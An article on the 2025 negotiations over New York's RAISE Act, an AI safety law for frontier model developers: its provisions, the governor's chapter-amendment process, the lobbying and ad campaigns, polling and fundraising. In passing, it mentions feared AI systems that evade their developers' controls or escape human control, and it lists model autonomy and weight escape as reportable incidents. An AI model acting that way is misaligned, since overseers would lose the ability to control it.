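# The negotiations between Governor Hochul and the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, June to December 2025

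## The bill, its sponsors and the governor's power to seek changes

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that requires developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents to the state. Both houses of the legislature passed it on 12 June 2025. It reached Governor Kathy Hochul on 9 December, after California had enacted a weaker law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Hochul opened the talks by proposing to replace the entire bill with wording almost identical to California's, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), and for a time the two sides seemed stuck. On 19 December she signed the bill as passed, in return for a promise that the legislature would amend it in the new year. The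 amended law would follow SB 53 in most respects, but with a shorter deadline for incident reports, more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee developers. The sponsors gave up the bill's ban on releasing unsafe models and its test for which companies the law covers. The amendment became law in March 2026.

Hochul had been governor since 2021. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, and Alex Bores, an Assembly member from Manhattan, sponsored the bill in their respective houses. Bores was also running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, so the bill's fate mattered to his campaign. The Senate majority leader, Andrea Stewart-Cousins, and the Assembly speaker, Carl Heastie, were also involved, because any agreement with a governor depends on their votes. All five are Democrats, but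 both parties supported the bill in the Senate, where the vote was 58 to 1, according to PRIA's legislative tracker entry, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*.

The bill, the dates of its passage and delivery, and the constitutional rules are public record, but the talks were private. Reporters learned what Hochul had first proposed from anonymous sources who had read the document.

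### What the passed bill required

The sponsors' stated purpose was to require safety reports for powerful models "in order to limit critical harm" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). They pointed to AI companies and scientists who were preparing for systems that could carry out devastating cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or get around their developers' controls. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), when Bores introduced the bill he asked developers to have a safety plan, to have a third party review it, not to fire employees who flag risks, and to disclose major security incidents.

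The A print of the bill, dated 3 June and still published by the New York State Senate, required a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers. The sponsors removed both provisions when they amended the bill again on 9 June, and the legislature passed the resulting B print on 12 June. Bores said they dropped the whistleblower protections because state labor law already covered most of the same conduct. Summaries have confused the bill's versions ever since. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists third-party review among the duties in the bill awaiting Hochul's signature, although the B print had no audit requirement. Berman and Oberfield, both practicing lawyers, combine the lower fines that Hochul negotiated in December with the passed bill's start date of ninety days after signing, although the agreed changes moved the start to 2027.

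The B print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), is therefore the relevant text for the negotiations. Its central term is "frontier model". A model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computational operations (individual arithmetic steps) and the computing power for the final training run cost more than $100 million. A model also qualified if its developer made it from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" and the computing cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one of similar ability.

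"Critical harm" meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to money or property, caused or materially enabled by a developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model. The harm also had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. On a plain reading, the definition would exclude a billion-dollar blackout caused by a hacker using a model as a tool, since a human directed the attack and used no such weapon. Where another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

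Hochul and the sponsors later fought over five provisions built on these definitions. One applied the B print's duties to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Revenue did not matter, so the law could cover a company with rich investors and few customers. It did not cover universities doing academic research. People close to the talks told Lapowsky that the distillation clause was meant to cover companies like China's DeepSeek (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*), though it would have covered only those that also passed the $100 million threshold.

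Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol". It had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm and against theft or misuse of the model, and detail the tests for deciding whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The developer could redact trade secrets and other sensitive information from the public copy, but the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could demand a copy with almost no redactions. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests.

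Under the bill's deployment prohibition, a single sentence, a large developer could not deploy any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the ban as covering models that the developer itself "determines" to be too risky, but the B print has no such qualification. A developer that judged its model safe could still have had to argue in court over the meaning of "unreasonable", which the bill did not define. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this open standard gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. The complaint has some merit, but the attorney general could only bring a civil action, and a judge would have decided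 it.

The bill required developers to report an incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division within seventy-two hours of learning of it or having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. Critical harm was itself a reportable incident. Four other events also counted, even if no one had been harmed, when they gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a critical failure of its controls, or unauthorized use.

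Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so private citizens could not sue under it. A court could order a developer to comply and impose civil penalties, which could reach tens of millions of dollars for repeated violations.

### Delivery and the ten-day clock

In New York, months can pass between a bill's passage and its delivery to the governor. Article IV, section 7 of the state constitution (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*) requires the legislature to present every passed bill to the governor but sets no date. According to *The Bill Passed*, by the open-government group Reinvent Albany, the governor's office "calls up" bills in batches when it is ready for them, under an old informal agreement, and the most contentious bills usually come last. The practical reason for this arrangement is the volume of bills. The two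 houses gave final approval to 563 bills in roughly the last week of the 2025 session, by City & State's count (2025).

The legislature could insist on its own timetable for sending bills to the governor, but its leaders have typically agreed not to, according to Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). The Senate passed the RAISE Act first, and its rules call for such bills to be delivered within 45 days unless the sponsor asks the chamber to hold them. That period ran from 12 June to 27 July. Open States' *S 6953* lists no action between passage and 9 December, so Gounardes presumably made the customary request. He could have withdrawn it at any time, and the Senate would then have had seven days to send the bill. A sponsor who does that forces the governor to decide, and the governor may well veto the bill.

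The Senate formally held the bill until December, and until then Hochul faced no deadline to act on it. Several writers nevertheless describe the bill as being on her desk during that time. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, says it was there "for months", and the Reason Foundation says it arrived on 12 June.

After a bill is delivered to her, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or veto it by returning it with objections. If she does neither, it becomes law. Hochul therefore had to act on the RAISE Act within that time if she wanted to keep the sponsors' version from becoming law unchanged.

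The constitution counts the ten days "after" presentation, so the first day is the one after delivery. Open States and PRIA both record delivery on Tuesday 9 December 2025, which made Wednesday the 10th day one. Sundays are not counted, so Hochul's last day to act was Saturday the 20th, the date Lapowsky gave.

Other reports differ, perhaps because they counted the days differently. Dayen wrote that the talks would end on 19 December, counting from the Tuesday when Hochul sent lawmakers her marked-up text. Counting ten days from the 9th gives the 19th if Sunday is included, or if Sunday is skipped and the 9th counts as day one. A source told Axios that the ten-day period began when Hochul sent her changes back. The bill was delivered to her that same Tuesday, and only the delivery has any constitutional effect.

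Dayen also gave 31 December as the last day for signing or vetoing the bill. That date reflects a different limit, since the governor customarily acts by the end of the year on every bill the legislature has passed. According to Reinvent Albany, when a bill is delivered on or after 22 December, the governor has thirty days to act, and the bill dies if she does not. The practice relies on the constitution's provision for bills left over at the legislature's "final adjournment". Reinvent Albany doubts that it is lawful, because the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s, but the group found no case in which lawmakers had challenged it in court. The RAISE Act was delivered on 9 December, so the practice did not apply to it.

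### Signing in return for a promise

A governor who dislikes part of a bill can veto all of it or sign all of it. Under the court's decision in *King v. Cuomo*, the legislature must strictly follow the constitution's steps for making law and cannot add its own. New York's politicians nevertheless use a middle course, the chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the bill and the legislature passes a second law to change it.

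The governor's office sends the sponsors a marked-up text (redline). The governor, the two legislative leaders, the sponsors and their staffs then negotiate in private. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill unchanged and issues an approval memorandum outlining the promised changes. In the next session, the sponsors introduce those changes as a new bill with its own number. Both houses pass it, usually between January and March, and the governor signs it too. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains that the original text is the law until the governor signs the second bill. The RAISE Act was amended this way. The New York State Senate publishes the amendment as a separate bill, which rewrites the article of law that S6953-B had added.

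New York's governor has an item veto that covers only items of appropriation. She can use it alone, and the legislature needs two-thirds of each house to restore what she strikes out. The RAISE Act appropriated no money, so Hochul could not strike any of its text. Her redline was a proposal that needed the other side's agreement. Dayen says so too, but he wrongly calls her power to seek changes "a form of a line-item veto".

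Hochul has made this kind of offer more than any governor before her. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that she had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. She had vetoed about one in eight. She has blamed the legislature, saying that passing 500 bills in a week leaves no room for negotiation beforehand. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal replied that in his experience the governor's office discussed very little with lawmakers during the session. He also thought it suited her to delay until the holidays, when few people were watching.

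Gounardes and Bores could see from two earlier Hoylman-Sigal bills how Hochul might treat theirs. The LLC Transparency Act would have put the owners of anonymous shell companies in a public database. In December 2023, Hochul obtained an amendment that closed the database to the public, and she signed the bill. Reinvent Albany, which had backed the bill, said it would have preferred a veto because the public could then have seen what had happened. Hochul twice proposed sweeping changes to the Grieving Families Act late in the year and then refused to negotiate further. Lawmakers rejected the changes, and she vetoed the bill both times, blaming the legislature.

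A veto would have forced the sponsors of the RAISE Act to start again in the next session. Lawmakers usually accept a governor's amendments to avoid this, because they can then announce a new law and, as Hoylman-Sigal said, come back for the rest later. Advocates are less sure that they can get the rest later. They told Bragg and Mellins that once a governor has signed part of a bill, it is hard to raise enthusiasm for the part she removed.

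Hochul took a different risk by signing. Reinvent Albany calls the legislature's promise to amend a "handshake", and no court would enforce it. Had the legislature broken that promise, the original RAISE Act would have remained law, including its prohibition on deployment, and a December signing meant it would have taken effect in March. But the risk was small. Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that had ever failed, and when Democrats took the Senate from Republicans in 2019, they passed six that the previous legislature had not. Legislative leaders who broke a promise to the governor in January would also need her signature on several hundred bills by the following December.

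Hochul also risked an override, though the vote counts made one look more likely than it was. Enacting a bill over a veto takes two-thirds of the members elected to each house, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. Democrats held only 40 Senate seats in January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Senate*, but the bill had won 58 Senate votes in June. Still, voting against a governor of one's own party is much harder than voting for a bill. When Bragg and Mellins wrote, Democrats had held veto-proof majorities for three sessions and had never overridden Hochul. Richard Gottfried, who sat in the Assembly for 52 years, called an override "the nuclear option" and said any governor has "got bigger bombs" than the legislature.

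## June to early December 2025: the bill waits while California acts

The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June and delivered it to Hochul on 9 December, 180 days later. On 29 September, 109 days into that period, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, signed SB 53. This gave Hochul the first comparable state law to set beside the contested New York bill, and the largest AI companies would have to follow it whatever New York did.

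### What the two sides are known to have said to each other

Requests for a veto began within a week of the bill's passage. On 17 June, Hedger (2025) wrote to Hochul on behalf of NetChoice, an internet industry trade association. He objected in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules, blame developers for what malicious users did, rest on vague standards, slow innovation and violate the First Amendment by compelling speech. He wanted federal regulation instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) asked for a veto the same day and also complained that developers would be liable for actions outside their control.

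Both groups overstated the point about liability, because the passed bill set strict conditions for holding a developer responsible for harm that someone else inflicted. Hedger's objection about vagueness was stronger, since much depended on words like "reasonable" and "appropriately".

By 23 June, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul urged to veto AI and social media bills* (2025) had suggested that Hochul might seek changes in exchange for her signature, which could avoid alienating companies, civil rights groups or legislators. No letter, draft or note of a meeting between the governor's office and the sponsors has surfaced from the months before December, so it is unknown whether her office raised any changes with Gounardes and Bores that summer.

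Indirect evidence suggests that little negotiating took place before the bill was delivered to Hochul in December. In early October, sources told the AI news site Transformer that they expected negotiations with the governor to start in earnest in the coming weeks (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). On 18 November, Tech Brew (2025) still described the bill as waiting for a signature, and Bores said only that Hochul had until roughly the end of the year. Berman and Oberfield mention "vigorous negotiations" only after the December delivery. Lapowsky called Hochul's proposal to strike the whole text her "opening salvo". Nobody has said publicly that the sponsors saw an earlier draft.

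In a January 2026 interview with San Francisco Public Press, Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on following California, and said that he and his colleagues had failed to change its position. The published interview gives no dates for those exchanges, so they may all have taken place in December. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul on 3 October, but the newspaper's account mentions no discussion of the bill.

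Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies a draft in the autumn of 2024 and a second that December, before introducing the bill. He said some groups engaged in detail, while others, particularly Californian venture capital groups, declined to exchange marked-up drafts and later paid for campaigns against the bill. By his account, AI companies could comment on the wording more than a year before the governor's first known proposal.

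### How SB 53 changed the choice

Until September 2025, the obvious precedent for Hochul was Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stronger California AI safety bill that had met fierce opposition from industry. In June 2025 MultiState expected a similar lobbying campaign against the RAISE Act. After Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a veto would have meant that Hochul was rejecting AI safety rules altogether while California enforced its own. But she could now weaken New York's bill and still claim to be keeping pace with California.

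The sponsors responded to SB 53 on the day Newsom signed it. In *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) stressed the similarities between the two measures. They wrote that both would make the most advanced developers plan for serious risks, and that together the two states could create a "de facto national standard". They did not call SB 53 a minimum or list what their own bill would add to it.

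In December, Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that the sponsors had previously said they wanted to treat California's law, SB 53, as a floor rather than a ceiling, but it did not date the remark. Bores called SB 53 a "good first step that states should build upon" in WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025), also published that month.

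The other side also appealed to a national standard. Julie Samuels, who runs the New York technology trade association Tech:NYC, told WRVO in December that copying California would produce "a de facto national standard", the phrase the sponsors had used in September. She meant that the two laws would have nearly the same wording, while the sponsors had meant that they would share a purpose. Anyone worried mainly about a patchwork of state laws would prefer her version.

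The dates cast doubt on accounts that suggest the sponsors designed the RAISE Act to improve on SB 53. San Francisco Public Press, for instance, writes that Gounardes saw a dangerous flaw in California's rules on reporting incidents and drafted his bill to avoid it. But by the newspaper's own account, California lawmakers weakened those rules in the weeks before they passed SB 53 in September, and New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June. The sponsors may well have wanted a stronger law than California was considering, but they could not have drafted the bill in response to that later amendment.

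### From a veto to a match with California

The change in the opponents' demands is hard to date. Tech:NYC is the clearest case, although it did not openly ask for a veto in its first statement, on 18 June. It said that the legislation "misses the mark" and offered to keep working with policymakers (Tech:NYC, 2025). It also warned of heavy burdens on startups. That warning fits poorly with the RAISE Act, which was limited to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the statement covered several bills at once.

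Dayen reported on 11 December that a representative of the association had recently told *The New York Times* that it wanted the RAISE Act to resemble California's law more closely. Samuels then made the same case to City & State, in the article that Route Fifty republished, saying that California's framework was "already more or less agreed to". Tech:NYC was willing to demand a veto of other bills, as it did in a coalition letter to Hochul on 1 December, *Request for Veto of S.929/A.2141 (NY Health Information Privacy Act)* (2025). On the RAISE Act, it seems to have judged that it could accept a law like California's, though it may not have wanted an exact copy. Lapowsky's sources said that it had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's.

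NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, had asked for a veto, and neither is on record as later supporting a bill that matched California's law instead. In October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Transformer still listed both among the groups that had called for a veto. It quoted a letter in which Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The article does not date the letter, which may predate SB 53. Before the bill passed, several associations had made a similar argument in a joint letter that called it premature, published by the R Street Institute (2025).

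Axios reported in December that AI companies and startups, which it did not name, had been suggesting that the bill mirror SB 53 more closely. The evidence therefore shows that this new request was gaining support within the industry by early December, but not that the groups behind the June veto letters had changed their minds.

They would have had reasons to. A New York copy of SB 53 would have answered most of Hedger's objections by matching California's rules and dropping the deployment prohibition. His First Amendment objection would have remained, since California also requires developers to publish safety information. The copy would have cost companies little extra. Lapowsky pointed out that large developers already had to meet these requirements in California, so a copy would mainly let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of her sources saw little difference between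 signing such a bill and vetoing the original.

In October, insiders told Transformer that an outright veto was unlikely, especially after SB 53, but they worried that industry pressure would weaken the bill. They expected serious talks within weeks and a signature by early January, if not well before. A veto was still a real possibility, since Hochul vetoed about one bill in six in 2025 (140 vetoed and 713 signed), according to a summary by a Democratic club, Village Independent Democrats' *2025 Year End Albany Wrap Up* (2026). Hochul did sign the bill, and it was weakened. Whether serious talks began within weeks is unconfirmed, because the next documented step came two months later, when Hochul called the bill up on Monday 8 December.

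### Why the bill waited until December

Much of the delay was ordinary for Albany. MultiState told its readers on 17 June that a decision could come as late as New Year's Eve, and cited a bill to ban non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining rival firms. Lawmakers passed that bill in June 2023, and Hochul requested it on 22 December and then vetoed it. The queue of bills in 2025 was also long. The New York Public Interest Research Group's *End of Legislative Session Review 2025* (2025) reports that the two houses passed 856 bills by July, up from 805 in the same months of 2024.

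Other technology bills moved on a similar schedule that year. The Health Information Privacy Act, which would have restricted what businesses could do with health data, had also passed the legislature by mid-June. On 19 December, the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed her veto of the health privacy bill. If she vetoed it that day, the ten-day rule means she received it no earlier than 8 December, about when she received the RAISE Act. In the second week of December she signed a bill on AI-generated performers in advertisements, so that bill cannot have reached her before late November. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) reported that she signed more bills on AI and social media in the days before 22 December.

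Hochul also left a contested technology bill waiting the following year. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 she had still not acted on a moratorium on large data centers, which technology firms strongly opposed. She had just vetoed the accuracy-warning bill, which the industry also disliked, so contested technology bills do not always wait until the last weeks of the year.

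Custom allowed but did not require Hochul to wait. Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Hochul used nearly all the time available. She could have waited slightly longer, because by custom, delivery of the bill on or after 22 December would have pushed the decision into January.

Hochul may have been waiting to see what Newsom would sign in California, which would have been a good reason to leave the bill alone until the end of September. But neither she nor her staff has given this reason in a published statement, and it doesn't explain the 71 days after Newsom's signature, since she could have sent the sponsors his text in October.

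Federal politics may explain some of that later delay. Republicans in Congress were trying to block state AI laws, and President Trump was preparing an executive order with the same aim. On 8 December, the day she called up the bill, Hochul told reporters that "it would be devastating if the federal government removed our ability" to protect residents. WRVO reported that she acknowledged the order had become part of her decision-making. The same day, the bill's sponsors attacked Trump's plan in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025), calling it a gift to technology billionaires. Still, Hochul sent her rewrite on 9 December without waiting to read the order, which Trump signed on the 11th. She called up the bill just as Trump announced his plan, but the timing could be a coincidence.

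Dayen offered a less flattering explanation, based on sources who suggested that Hochul had let the bill linger to extract as much as possible from both sides. Supporters and opponents of the bill both held fundraisers for her while it was pending, which is consistent with the claim. But the sources are unnamed, Dayen does not say how they knew her motives, and people close to the bill were furious with her when he wrote. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on government decisions. The timing doesn't show whether the claim is true, because Albany customarily leaves contentious bills until last, which would have caused much the same delay anyway.

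## Lobbying, advertising and fundraising aimed at the governor

Hochul faced no deadline until December, so both sides had almost six months to try to influence her. Opponents of the RAISE Act hired lobbyists and bought advertising, while supporters relied mainly on endorsements, letters and a favorable poll. People on each side also raised money for her 2026 re-election campaign.

### The campaign against the bill

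Venture capital firms paid for much of the opposition. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that two California firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, were backing a lobbying push for a veto. Andreessen Horowitz also backed the American Innovators Network, an industry group whose spending is better documented than any other opponent's. Transformer found in state disclosure records that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025. One of them, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting people to speak up for "responsible AI" and generating local support through social media, petitions and community outreach.

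The network also advertised directly to voters. It sent text messages, and Gounardes later joked to San Francisco Public Press that they warned the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". Between late June and early October, the network spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act, which appeared more than six million times. It spent another $57,000 to $70,000 on Facebook ads from the start of June to early August, and those appeared about two million times. Some of the Facebook ads supplied a form letter to send to the governor's office. Part of this money went toward fighting other New York bills, and the same person may have seen an ad many times, so the totals are a poor measure of how many New Yorkers the campaign reached.

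By 12 November the network and NetChoice were pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lobbied under their own names. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported on 3 December that the two companies had concentrated their spending on "bills like the RAISE Act", a phrase that covers more than one bill.

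The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, ran a smaller campaign. Its ads began on 23 November under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". They cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and had a potential audience of more than two million people, according to *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), which cites Meta's public ad library. The alliance's members included Meta, IBM and Intel, as well as New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the ads. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by the time the article was published. There is no evidence that any university approved the campaign.

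Leading the Future instead targeted Bores himself. It is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, where Bores once worked. By 17 November the network had named Bores as its first target. That day the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, congratulated him and called the attack a boost to his reputation.

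The first attack ad followed in the week of 8 December, the same week Hochul sent lawmakers her rewrite. Think Big, a Leading the Future committee, paid for it. According to Dayen, the ad accused Bores of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would cause job losses in New York.

Leading the Future had promised to spend $100 million on the midterm elections as a whole. Bores's claim, relayed by Fox News, that he was the target of a $100 million ad campaign therefore seems overstated. Neither Dayen nor Lapowsky gives a figure for what Leading the Future had spent against him by then.

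On the day Hochul signed the bill, the sponsors announced that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken it (New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025)). The sums that Transformer and Field itemized come to roughly $400,000, including money spent on other bills. The sponsors' figure may be right if it includes what Alphabet and Meta spent on lobbying and what was spent on attacking Bores, but they published no breakdown.

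### What the opponents argued

The AI Alliance made the most specific case, on behalf of developers of open source models, who publish their models so that anyone can download, change and run them. In a letter to Heastie and Stewart-Cousins on 10 June, two days before the bill passed, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that these developers could not foresee or prevent every misuse, because other people control a model once it is public. It said large developers would therefore stop releasing open models in New York or forbid New York companies to use them, and startups would have to pay for a closed model or make do with an outdated one.

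The alliance made a better argument about startups than opponents' usual complaint that the bill would burden small companies, which the bill's $100 million threshold excluded. It accepted that the duties fell on large developers, but argued that startups would suffer because they depend on what those developers give away. It offered no evidence that any developer planned to withdraw a model. But the bill would have put open developers in a harder position than competitors that keep control of their models, because a developer can't restrict a model it has already published if it later finds a danger.

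After the bill passed, the AI Alliance put up a campaign page with further objections, some of them inaccurate. It warned that developers would have to report unauthorized use of a published model within seventy-two hours, which it called infeasible. Under the bill, unauthorized use counted as an incident only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Alliance also said the bill covered any developer that spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or one distilled from it. The $5 million figure was the cost test for a distilled model, and the developer still had to pass the $100 million threshold.

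The alliance also objected to identifying dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. Developers can build equally capable models with less computing as methods improve, so the alliance called the bill "obsolete before it is even voted on". The distillation clause partly met this objection by covering some cheaper models, but it did not cover an efficient model from a company that had never spent $100 million. Matching California would not have fixed the problem either, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

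Opponents also worried about the bill's open-ended standards. Hedger argued that developers could not predict what would count as "reasonable" and compared holding them responsible for misuse to blaming a carmaker when a driver speeds. Ranjit Singh, of the think tank Data & Society, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", but that many laws have this problem.

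Leading the Future objected to regulation by individual states. Its leaders called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow American companies and help China overtake them. Bores and Gounardes agreed that a federal standard would be better but did not want to wait for one. Gounardes said Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag".

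### The supporters' case and campaign

Bores argued that voluntary promises had already failed. Leading AI companies had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but he told Transformer that the companies were not doing the right checks and were releasing models without publishing safety information. He blamed commercial pressure, arguing that a company that has to meet a quarterly profit target or raise money has a strong incentive to cut corners on its safety plan. He wanted the law to counter that incentive.

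The sponsors also cited the International AI Safety Report, whose expert advisers come from thirty countries. It warned that AI systems might soon enable hacking or biological attacks, or escape human control. Opponents mostly disputed whether New York should regulate such risks and whether this bill would reduce them, rather than whether the risks exist.

The bill's many supporters included labor groups, startups, investors and AI experts, among them Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known scientists. San Francisco Public Press counted 73 letters in favor among the 79 submitted to legislators while they were considering the bill. Hochul's office may have received a very different mix.

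Supporters often said that 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. The number comes from *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025), which Matthew Shelter, the head of Beacon Research, published three days before the bill passed. Shelter reported that his firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025 and found 84% in favor and 8% opposed. He also reported that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the bill.

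The poll warrants caution. Shelter's article is labelled "sponsored content" but does not name the sponsor, identify who commissioned the survey or give the question's wording. Shelter describes the bill as making companies test for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid, before releasing their products. If the interviewers described it that way and left out the opponents' case, a large majority is unsurprising. Shelter had also worked for years with the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee, and his article urged legislators to pass the bill. The interviews took place before the sponsors dropped the audit requirement and whistleblower protections on 9 June, so voters could not have been judging the final text. The poll is decent evidence that New Yorkers liked the idea of AI safety rules, but it cannot show that they preferred the RAISE Act to a copy of SB 53, the choice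 Hochul faced in December.

Some people in the AI safety community lobbied Hochul as individual constituents. Around 9 December, an anonymous or pseudonymous contributor to an online forum posted *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. The writer estimated that they had spent 20 hours researching it.

In the post, the writer asked New Yorkers to phone Hochul's office and tell her to keep the provisions that went beyond SB 53. The writer called these differences small but worth having, and admitted having no idea where Hochul stood or whether a few calls would matter. The writer also noted that two opinion columns against the bill had appeared on the same day with identical text under different brand names. The writer suspected a content farm but did not establish who had placed them.

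The largest public appeal came after Hochul had sent out her rewrite. On Friday 12 December, more than 150 parents asked her to sign the bill without changes (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*). The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published their letter. Some had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. The parents argued that companies were building powerful AI into products used by millions of minors, and could keep an extreme safety problem secret if they found one.

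The parents also overstated what the bill would do. They wrote that if a model encouraged self-harm in minors, the bill would stop the company from releasing it until the company had fixed the problem. The deployment prohibition applied only to an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a threshold meant for mass casualties or enormous losses, so it almost certainly would not have covered a chatbot that drove individual teenagers to hurt themselves.

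Two days later, the *Buffalo News* published an opinion piece by Matthew Steves and Kate Francke, who asked why students had to follow rules when AI companies did not. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2025) promoted the article and the letter together as a final push. By then, supporters were trying to undo a proposal that had already been made.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

The two companies said little in public before the signing. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position, but he complained that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Gounardes told TechCrunch that this criticism "misses the mark" because he had written the bill to exclude such companies (*New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*). OpenAI, Google and Meta did not reply to TechCrunch's requests for comment.

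Bores said he had privately consulted companies including OpenAI and Anthropic on his drafts of the bill, and those talks led to the removal of some provisions, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, a November TechCrunch article. Anthropic had been more public in California, where it supported SB 53 and spent $200,000 on lobbying over it.

OpenAI's president, Brockman, was funding a group that attacked the bill's sponsor, but that does not establish what OpenAI itself told Hochul. After Hochul signed the bill, both companies told *The New York Times* that they supported the law and welcomed having similar rules in two large states, according to Andrews. Neither is on record as having publicly asked her for that outcome before she signed.

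### Fundraisers for Hochul

Prominent AI experts and software engineers attended the fundraiser that Bores co-hosted at a Manhattan restaurant on 3 October. San Francisco Public Press, citing *The New York Times*, puts the proceeds at nearly $250,000, and Lapowsky gives $250,000. Bores was openly raising money for Hochul while she was deciding what to do with his bill, so the bill's supporters were not relying on argument alone.

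The opponents' fundraising is less well documented. Dayen wrote on 11 December that Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor, and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Conway had opposed the bill for months and was also backing Leading the Future. San Francisco Public Press, again citing the *Times*, reports that Conway and Samuels, Tech:NYC's president, helped Hochul raise money on a trip to San Francisco. The two accounts may refer to the same event. Neither gives an amount, so it is unclear which side raised more.

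San Francisco Public Press also writes that Leading the Future donated to Hochul's re-election campaign. No other account confirms this, and the newspaper may have confused the super PAC with the American Innovators Network, another group that Andreessen Horowitz supports. In the same passage, it credits the super PAC with the campaign to "champion responsible AI", a phrase that Transformer found in the network's contract with J Strategies.

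### Whether the pressure moved her

Devoe denied that donations influenced Hochul and told Lapowsky that the governor judges every bill on its merits. A governor's office would say this whether or not it was true. But the donations are weak evidence against her, because she accepted money from both sides and then proposed a text that only one side wanted.

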